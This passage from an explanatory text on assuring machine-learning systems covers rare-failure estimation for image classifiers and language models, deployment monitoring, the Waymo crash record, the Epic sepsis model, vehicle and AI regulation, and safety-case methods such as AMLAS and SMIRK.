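A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so no computer could divide the space of possible images into cells and test them all. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compressed each image into eight numbers and rebuilt an approximate image from them. They estimated the operational profile in this compressed space. They then rebuilt an image for each data point, sampled some of these images at random, and measured how often small random changes to them caused errors.

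The rebuilt images keep the main features of the objects but blur the background. The test images are therefore cleaner than those the camera would supply, and failures that depend on silt or glare may never appear. The sampled regions also surround only collected images, so situations nobody photographed get no weight. In the underwater study, Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one labelled object, although a vehicle inspecting a crowded site would encounter many such scenes.

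A few regions can dominate the result. For handwritten digits, the weights were so uneven that the estimated variance fluctuated as the sample grew, and the upper bound stayed loose. The estimates for small photographs of objects and animals were steadier because their profile was flatter. An assessor could use either estimate to compare two versions of a network or to help set a Bayesian prior, but should not treat it as a measured failure rate without trials in real conditions.

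### Rare failures of language models

A language model that misbehaves once in a million responses would look excellent in an ordinary test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) points out that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so that rate would mean more than 2,500 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million responses without a failure. Measuring it to within about 10 per cent takes around 100 failures, which at one in a million means around 100 million responses.

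Researchers are adapting methods from physics that find rare events with fewer samples. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) distinguish estimating how often such events happen from exploring what they are like, much as engineers distinguish assessment testing from debug testing.

Liu and colleagues generate many responses to one prompt in parallel and pause them at intervals. They group the unfinished responses by the model's internal activity and later by how harmful the text already looks. Promising groups get more copies, and common groups get fewer. Each copy carries a weight, and copying doesn't change a group's total weight. If a partial response with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 0.001. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses, which is correct on average however the groups are chosen.

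One test of the method used a small story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation of one prompt about 1.24 times in 100,000. Forty runs of one version gave an average estimate of 1.25. This agreement is partly luck, because the 1.24 figure comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million and could easily be off by a quarter. Estimates from single runs typically varied by 2.07 per 100,000, which is more than the average estimate itself. The best versions were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while grouping the responses at random made the method several times less efficient. For a modern model with 8 billion parameters, the rarest harmful behaviour in the main results occurred about once in 400 responses, so the method has not yet been shown to work on one-in-a-million failures of such models.

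Definitions of harm change, so a further experiment by Liu and colleagues is useful for assurance. They widened the definition after generating the stories and reused the same samples to estimate the new rate. Two other methods, which steer the model towards the original kind of harm, underestimated that rate by about 60 per cent. The best versions of the weighted method were within about 2 per cent of the reference.

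Other work treats the input, rather than the output, as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a random input makes a model choose one particular word or word fragment next. The method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. Parulekar and Liu could check their estimates because the models had only one to four layers and earlier researchers had run more than 4 billion random inputs through them.

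For probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates were more scattered. The top-ranked method changed with how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. A safety assessor would usually prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low, and an estimate of zero is the most dangerous because it looks like proof of safety.

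All these estimates apply to a single prompt or an artificial stream of inputs. A product's failure rate also depends on how often users send each kind of prompt, so it is a weighted sum, as it was for the underwater vehicle. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to extrapolate from a limited set of test prompts. Researchers estimate the probability that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, to predict the highest probability among the far larger number of prompts that users will send.

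If the worst of 1,000 test prompts causes harm once in a million responses, the worst of 10 million real prompts may cause it far more often. The forecast estimates how much more often, but it is reliable only if the test prompts resemble real ones and the most extreme cases follow the same pattern as less extreme ones. The paper leaves uncertainty ranges to future work and suggests updating the forecasts with deployment data, which would show whether users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

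## Evidence from systems in use

Deployment data can correct a forecast because they come from the inputs a system actually receives. Before release, engineers have to estimate the operational profile, guess how people will behave around the system and list the hazards they can think of. Operation tests all of these guesses together and exposes the system to situations nobody anticipated.

Monitoring reveals a failure only after someone has been exposed to it. Operators also learn only about the events that somebody records, so a month with few reports may mean that the system is safe or that the reporting channel is poor. Monitoring can check the earlier evidence but is a poor replacement for it.

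### One indicator, from assumption to action

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which people should doubt the claim. Total distance driven is not such an indicator, because no value of it would contradict a claim in the safety case.

School buses provide an example. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, filed a recall because a software fault could make its cars drive past such buses. Suppose a safety case assumes that the cars wrongly pass at most 1 stopped bus in 10,000, and that the fleet meets 2,000 of them a week (both figures are invented). A fleet exactly at that limit would average 0.8 wrongful passes every four weeks. The operator could then set two thresholds:

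| Passes in four weeks | Chance at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 1,000 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 19% | 99.7% | Engineers review the recordings |
| 4 or more | 0.9% | 96% | Cars avoid school routes at school times until engineers find the cause |

The lower threshold will often give false alarms, so it should trigger only a response that takes little effort. The higher threshold rarely gives false alarms, but it is slow to detect a moderate problem. If the true rate were four times the limit, it would trigger in only about 40 per cent of four-week periods.

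The operator needs another source for the count besides the cars, such as cameras on the school buses, because a car that mistakes a school bus for a lorry will not log a school bus.

Waymo's school bus case shows why an indicator has to stay in place after a repair. Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that almost a year later NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after that date. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Neither the incident count nor the lack of citations is enough to determine whether the fix worked. A growing fleet meets more buses, so incidents could rise even as the rate falls, and citations depend on someone catching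 the car. Assessing the fix requires the number of passes per stopped bus, but even the total number of passes is hidden in the public filing.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash statistics would not have exposed the fault.

### Noticing a change before it causes failures

Some indicators track operating conditions instead of failures, and these can give much earlier warning. The underwater classifier from the reliability tables met its target of 500 failures per million encounters when 5 per cent of encounters were in murky water. If that share grows at the expense of clear water, the classifier misses the target once it reaches about 7 per cent.

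After 1,000 encounters, the operator would expect about 50 in murky water at the old share and 70 at the new one. Chance typically moves that count by about 7, so the change would probably stand out. The expected number of failures over the same period would rise only from 0.4 to 0.5, which is too small a rise to detect. Using the murky-water count as an early warning assumes that the failure rate within each kind of water has stayed the same.

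Murkiness is easy to monitor because engineers already know that it matters. To detect changes they have not anticipated, they can train a second classifier to distinguish recent images from the original test images. If it does no better than guessing on images not used in training, it has detected no difference between the two sets. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, something has changed, and an engineer can examine which features distinguish the new images. The change may be harmless, such as a new logo on the dock.

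Neither method needs correct labels for the new images, which saves labelling work but also means that they cannot detect a change in the correct answer. For example, if a city changes the meaning of a road marking, the images may look the same as before, but the old answer will be wrong. Detecting such a change requires people to regularly label a new sample of recent cases.

### Incident reports, restrictions and recalls

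Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they can reveal a hazard sooner. Aviation's confidential reporting systems exist partly for this reason. Driverless cars can also log hard braking or a narrow gap to a cyclist, even if nobody reports it.

Incident counts are misleading without a measure of exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents involving autonomous vehicles with 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California. The number of incidents was roughly flat and the rate per mile appeared to fall, but neither trend was statistically significant. The comparison is also rough, because the mileage covers only California while the incidents come from several places.

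An operator can respond to a report by restricting operating conditions while it looks for a repair. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports that Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after a car was swept onto a flooded road. A recall goes further, because the manufacturer has to declare a defect and correct it across the fleet. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall issued after cars drove past signs closing a ramp. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

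### The Waymo crash record

Waymo has the largest published record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo publishes its crash and mileage data for download. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which one of its cars was in contact with something while in transport, whoever was at fault.

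In this comparison, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The published figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 such crashes, and that human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 79 to 85 per cent. The table shows the main crash types.

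| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the remaining crashes, and other evidence suggests that in most of them another vehicle ran into the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but the interval for the second figure just includes no difference.

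Waymo produced the 271.3-million-mile figures itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers. The newest of these papers that Waymo lists was published in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. It also found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at junctions. The IIHS study is independent but smaller, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68 per cent fewer crashes, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent, and has been submitted to a journal.

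### Disputes over the comparison

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, whereas driverless-car companies must report even minor ones. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are not reported to police. The correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

Teoh and colleagues instead read the written accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent. This method depends on the readers' judgement and on accounts written by the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read such accounts. The model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed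 that it was.

The choice of area matters more than either correction. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 for human drivers across the wider urban area. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below its benchmark. Using matching definitions, Teoh and colleagues' figures give a reduction of 76 per cent. Comparing 0.67 directly with 1.27 would give 47 per cent, but Waymo's count includes unreported minor injuries and the 1.27 figure doesn't. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower than human drivers' looks solid, but anyone quoting a precise percentage should also say which benchmark produced it.

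Crash severity is also hard to compare between driverless and human-driven cars. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang attributes about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity to this. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have also fallen by 82 per cent. Towing is a worse measure of severity, because operators tow lightly damaged cars that cannot resume driving themselves.

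Critics also ask which human drivers Waymo should have to outperform. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter benchmark than the average, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for them. An insurance study that Waymo helped to produce did compare it with newer cars. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021.

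The campaign group Open Plans and researchers at Hunter College compared Waymo with New York City's professional drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reports that Waymo had about 67 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's taxis and ride-hail cars, but 1.5 times their rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. The second figure is based on three Waymo crashes. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in one of these, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars, one of which bumped an empty Waymo.

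The magazine City Journal, which favours allowing the service, found a more basic fault, which is that the count for professional drivers includes only injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause lasting disability. The usual definition of "serious injury" is much broader. The magazine's own estimate, that Waymo is about eight times better, assumes that professional drivers' crashes are as severe as everyone else's, which nobody has shown. Open Plans concedes that the data cannot settle the matter. Professional drivers are still a sensible benchmark because the cars would replace them, but a sound comparison would require New York to publish injury data with consistent definitions.

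### Outcomes still too rare to judge

Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the interval is roughly 85 to 99 per cent. But Waymo counts a crash in this category only when it has a police report confirming the severity, and marks the others as unknown, so the total could be higher, and three more confirmed cases would double it.

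Deaths are too rare to be used alone as a measure of safety. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in fatal crashes about once every 45 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have had a one-in-three chance of driving Waymo's 50 million miles without one, so the study's count of zero is weak evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer. Waymo agrees that it lacks the mileage to report on deaths separately, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic that it would take a billion miles.

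The record also includes little driving on freeways or in snow. The totals combine many software versions, so they describe the programme as a whole better than the version now on the road. A rate is usually unavailable for other companies because US law does not require them to publish their mileage.

### A sepsis alarm that did worse in use

Waymo's record broadly supports its developer's expectations, but a well-known medical model did not perform as its developer expected. Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, provided American hospitals with this model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

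They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not; guessing would score 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the figure in Michigan was 63 per cent. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

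These results come from one hospital, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. But hundreds of hospitals already had the model, and the problem became widely known only because one of them checked. Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on the alerts, because if early treatment prevents the sepsis the model predicted, a correct alert looks like a false alarm in the data.

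### Monitoring as a legal duty

Regulators increasingly require manufacturers to do this checking. EU Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first framework for approving automated driving systems, limits each system to stated operating conditions and requires tests of the whole vehicle's behaviour in chosen scenarios. Eriksson (2026) explains in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the regulation also relies on surveillance after the vehicle goes on sale.

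The United Nations has since adopted similar worldwide rules. Its vehicle standards forum approved them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have a safety management system, make a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. The regulation is number 185 and covers cars, buses and goods vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The transport association ERTICO gave its starting date as late July 2026, while Britain's transport department had expected early 2027. A working group is due to discuss in-service monitoring in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

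The EU's AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law but imposes similar duties on other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 72, providers must plan and run a system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the product's life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone has died. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

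### The road as a laboratory

Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, objects that the European regulation never resolves the uncertainty about a vehicle during approval. Instead, regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicle is on the market. He argues that this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes people on the street subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory". Pedestrians cannot opt out the way passengers can by choosing another taxi.

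Supporters of early release answer that waiting also leads to deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This argument depends on the cars being safer than human drivers when they are released, which is in doubt. City Journal makes the stronger point that politicians in New York demand statistical proof of safety while forbidding the driving that could produce it. No feasible amount of testing can establish very low failure rates in advance, so some uncertainty will remain whenever the cars are released.

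Staged release limits how many people bear that uncertainty. Suppose a new system is ten times as dangerous as Waymo's human benchmark. In its first million miles it would have about 38 injury crashes instead of 4, so the operator would know to stop. About 2 of those crashes would cause serious injury, compared with about 570 over 271 million miles. Small early stages work less well against a fault that appears only in snow, or one that rarely causes a crash but usually kills someone when it does.

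Staging does not resolve Eriksson's point about consent, but it makes the experiment easier to defend if someone other than the operator can stop it and the public can see the results. American rules do not do enough to make the results public. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present data system "isn't good enough" for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised driving.

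## How the evidence is combined in a safety case

An operator with crash records, test scores, proofs and explanations still has to decide whether together they justify running the system. A safety case is a written record of the reasons for that decision. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear plants, and European engineers have used them for decades.

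The argument matters because evidence rarely supports a safety claim directly. A network may find 96 per cent of the pedestrians in a set of simulated images, but this supports a claim about its performance on real roads only if the images resemble those roads. That resemblance is a second claim, which needs its own evidence.

### Two notations

An argument with dozens of claims is hard to follow in prose, so engineers usually draw it as a diagram. The two most popular notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The table shows how each labels the parts of an argument about a pedestrian detector.

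| Example | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Goal | Claim |
| Testing on people absent from the training images shows how it handles new people | Strategy | Argument |
| The report of that test | Solution | Evidence |
| Clear daylight on a rural road | Context | "Other" node |
| The test images resemble what the camera will see | Assumption | Side-claim |

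The notations differ most in their rules for assumptions. In GSN an engineer can state an assumption without supporting it, whereas in CAE an assumption that needs justifying becomes a side-claim with its own support.

CAE also has five standard kinds of step, which Dong and colleagues use in their underwater case. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, and substitution replaces it with a claim about something equivalent. Concretion makes a vague term precise, calculation derives a value, and evidence incorporation attaches a test result or a proof. Naming the step helps a reviewer because each kind tends to go wrong differently. A decomposition can leave out a part, and a substitution can rely on something that is not equivalent.

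### The six stages of the York method

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the safety argument alongside the learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a car that must recognise stop signs. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a GSN template with the details of its own system, and the completed templates together form the component's safety case.

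| Stage | What the team must produce | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component; safety requirements that do not mention machine learning | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model, and evidence that they preserve the intent of stage 1 | A precision score of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
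| 3. Data | Justified data requirements; separate data for development, internal testing and verification; a log and a validation report | Remove signs not used in Britain from images taken in Germany |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Choose between models by weighing missed signs against false ones |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers never used, with proofs where feasible, and a justification of those data | Find how much fog brings the score below 0.90 |
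| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about hardware, software and inputs; a validation report; an integration test plan and its results | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

Findings at a later stage can send developers back to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose clinical use revealed a new hazard. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. Its developers had to return to the hazard analysis that feeds into stage 1.

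The method takes that hazard analysis as given. The stage 1 template contains an explicit assumption that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for the component, and a flaw in those requirements would pass through all six stages. Paterson and colleagues also list unsettled questions, including how to set precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the desired properties of the data on safety grounds. They designed AMLAS mainly for components trained on labelled examples, and general-purpose models need a different kind of case.

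### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies seldom publish their safety cases, but members of a Swedish research project released the full safety argument, code and data for SMIRK, an emergency braking system they wrote. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) say they believe this work was the first full application of AMLAS by people who had not invented it. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

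The team made the operating conditions as easy as it could, with a rural single-lane road, clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one upright pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. At top speed a car covers just under 80 metres in four seconds, which is why most of the requirements apply up to that distance.

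The hazard analysis found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

To guard against ghost braking, the team added a check that rejects unfamiliar objects. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the part of the image that contains the supposed pedestrian. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the system rejects the object if the rebuilding error is large. A simple rule engine also applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground.

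The images came from 4,928 scripted scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes. Each figure appeared in only one of the three data sets. The detector trained on a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman. The final verification images showed a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the model led the testing. The table gives results from the verification images.

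| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the safeguard, the detector produces too many false detections. The safeguard cuts false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but increases missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

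Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the safeguard meets every requirement, but their figures for the five-image sequences contradict this. The written requirement allows 1 per cent of sequences to fail, whereas in the results section they test against a limit of 3 per cent. Under the written limit, neither version of the system meets every requirement.

The additional misses are also unevenly distributed. The safeguard rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians whom the detector had found, and the published breakdowns imply that all of these pedestrians were within 50 metres. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the rejections, or 92 per cent, and the businesswoman for only 13. His clothes may look unlike anything in the training images. The overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent does not show that the system performs worst for the construction worker, whose job requires him to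 stand in the road.

SMIRK also keeps treating an object as unfamiliar after rejecting it once. If the safeguard misjudged a pedestrian in a single image, SMIRK would not brake automatically for that pedestrian for the rest of the encounter.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape. These are good results, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, 25 successes would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11 per cent of encounters, with 95 per cent confidence.

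### What Borg and colleagues concede

The team acknowledges the simulator's limits. Nothing appears in a scene unless someone scripts it, and little varies apart from moving clouds, so the detector has been exposed to few of the objects that might confuse it on a real road. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature. The autoencoder worked so badly at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. The safety case also leaves out deliberate attacks.

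The researchers removed most of the record of who had contributed what because the companies in the project were very wary of liability. They accept that this weakens the work. An organisation running a real vehicle could not do the same, because someone has to be accountable for the decision to operate it.

### Agreement and conflict among the five kinds of evidence

Even this careful case contains few of the five kinds of evidence described so far:

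| Kind | What it could support | What SMIRK has |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | A determined search found no failure of a given type | A fixed grid of scenarios; the team left searches that hunt for failures to future work |
| Explanation | The detector responds to the person and not the background | Nothing |
| Verification | No change within a stated range can hide a pedestrian | Tests only, because the team judged proof methods too immature for its 7.5-million-parameter network |
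| Enhancement | A change has reduced a known weakness | The safeguard |
| Reliability | Failures are rare enough in use | Rates on scripted images, without an operational profile |

When a safety case includes several kinds of evidence, they can reinforce one another. For example, an explanation might show that a pedestrian detector relies on striped crossings. Testers could then search for cases where people are standing elsewhere, and a reliability estimate would show how often a car encounters such cases.

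Pieces of evidence can also conflict. Adversarial training made one of Dong and colleagues' networks more robust but nearly doubled its error rate on ordinary images. A developer could therefore have two versions of a network, each passing only one of the accuracy and robustness tests. The safety case has to report both results for the version that will go into service, because combining the better result from each version would describe a network that does not exist. The hazard analysis should determine which weakness matters more.

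A highly robust model can still fail completely. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every input "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless. They therefore count robustness towards reliability only where the unchanging answer is correct.

Falsification and reliability estimation need different test data. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to contain a larger share of difficult cases than the system would usually meet, because these expose faults. As with debug testing, the resulting score does not measure how often the system will fail in operation. A team therefore needs a separate data set for each purpose, or at least a record of how common each difficult case is in operation.

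### An attempt to join explanation, proof and search

If Huang is right that no single method is enough, a safety case depends on the links between methods. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, tried to build some of those links for reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error. They tested their approach on two simulated navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and a simulated insulin-dosing task.

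The method first explains the policy by sorting recorded situations into groups with readable descriptions, such as "near the start", and drawing a graph of how the policy moves between them. A program called a model checker then calculates whether the policy, as the graph represents it, reaches its goal as often as required without entering an unsafe group. If the checker finds no violation, the method searches for failures in situations the records barely cover, starting from the riskiest recorded ones.

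The checker found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. Le and colleagues then added a shield, which hands control to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. With the shield on, the checker found no violations, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2, so a safety case that cited only the checker's result would have been badly wrong.

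The graph explains much of this. Its actions matched the real policy's in more than 83 per cent of the groups in Navigation2, but in 51 per cent in Maze and 37 per cent for insulin dosing. When the match is poor, a correct calculation about the graph may reveal little about the policy.

Le and colleagues also prove that their method is unlikely to miss a violation if one exists. The proof assumes that every unsafe path either appears in the graph or starts from a group already marked as high-risk. It also assumes that the risk estimates are accurate to within a fixed margin everywhere, and that the method nearly always recognises unfamiliar situations. The experiments do not establish any of these assumptions.

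Accurate risk estimates are especially important because the same learned estimator is used to mark groups as unsafe, help choose where the search begins, determine what counts as a violation during the search, and trigger the shield. If it underestimates one kind of danger, all four uses can fail together, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Other researchers have strengthened individual links. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann start with a simplified model that includes everything the policy might do, and perhaps more, and refine it using counterexamples. If all the behaviour in this model is safe, so is the policy, provided the description of its surroundings is right. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines explanation with enhancement by turning a shield's decisions into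 small decision trees. A reviewer can then read and question individual rules, such as one that lets a vehicle keep its speed if the distance ahead is more than 5 metres. A traditional shield typically has thousands of states, too many to check this way.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Reviewers test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. SMIRK has examples of each. The construction worker's results cast doubt on the claim that the detector performs well whatever a pedestrian looks like. The sparse scenery weakens the inference from simulated to real roads. The change from 1 to 3 per cent undermines a test result, as does a smaller slip in which two tables give 2,972 and 2,927 for the same count of missed pedestrians. (The other figures show that 2,927 is right.)

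The developers can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt and explain why it is tolerable. They could answer the defeater about the construction worker by adding images of people in work clothes to the training data and testing the system on different images.

In 2020 Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter approach, Assurance 2.0, which makes this search for doubts part of writing the case. Authors build the argument from a few standard kinds of step, justify each with side-claims, and record the defeaters they considered and how they answered them. They should stop only when they can defend the view that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. They weigh evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, so a test that almost any detector would pass adds very little.

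This guards against collecting only favourable evidence. It cannot address doubts that nobody has thought of, and reviewers may disagree about which doubts are credible.

### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to calculate a figure for confidence in the whole safety case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined the published techniques for doing this in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. Proponents had mostly supported the techniques with examples in which the answer looked reasonable, rather than with experiments or historical studies. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed much more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

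Such figures are fragile because they depend on how the claims are related, which is usually what people know least about. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to be true and a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95 per cent. If the doubts never overlap, so that exactly one claim is always false, it is zero. Averaging is no better. If nine of ten claims score 95 per cent and an essential tenth scores zero, the average is still about 86 per cent.

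A calculation can still be useful for comparing possibilities, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a detector is good enough for real roads. A good detector passes a simulator test 90 per cent of the time, and a bad one 10 per cent of the time. If the detector passes two independent tests, the assessor's confidence rises to about 99 per cent.

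Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out the conditions in which bad detectors fail. If it does, a bad detector passes each test as often as a good one. The chance that a bad detector passes both tests is then 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17, while for a good one it is 0.9² = 0.81. Confidence after two passes is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.17), or about 83 per cent.

| Evidence | Confidence that the detector is good enough |
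|---|---|
| One test, simulator possibly flawed | 77.6% |
| Two tests, same simulator | 82.7% |
| Any number of tests, same simulator | Never above 83.3% |
| Two tests, separate simulators, each with its own 20% chance of a flaw | 92.3% |
| Two tests, same simulator, after checks cut the chance of a flaw to 5% | 94.2% |

The second test in the same simulator adds only about 5 percentage points, and a thousand more would add less than 1. With these invented figures, the assessor gains most from comparing the simulator with real roads.

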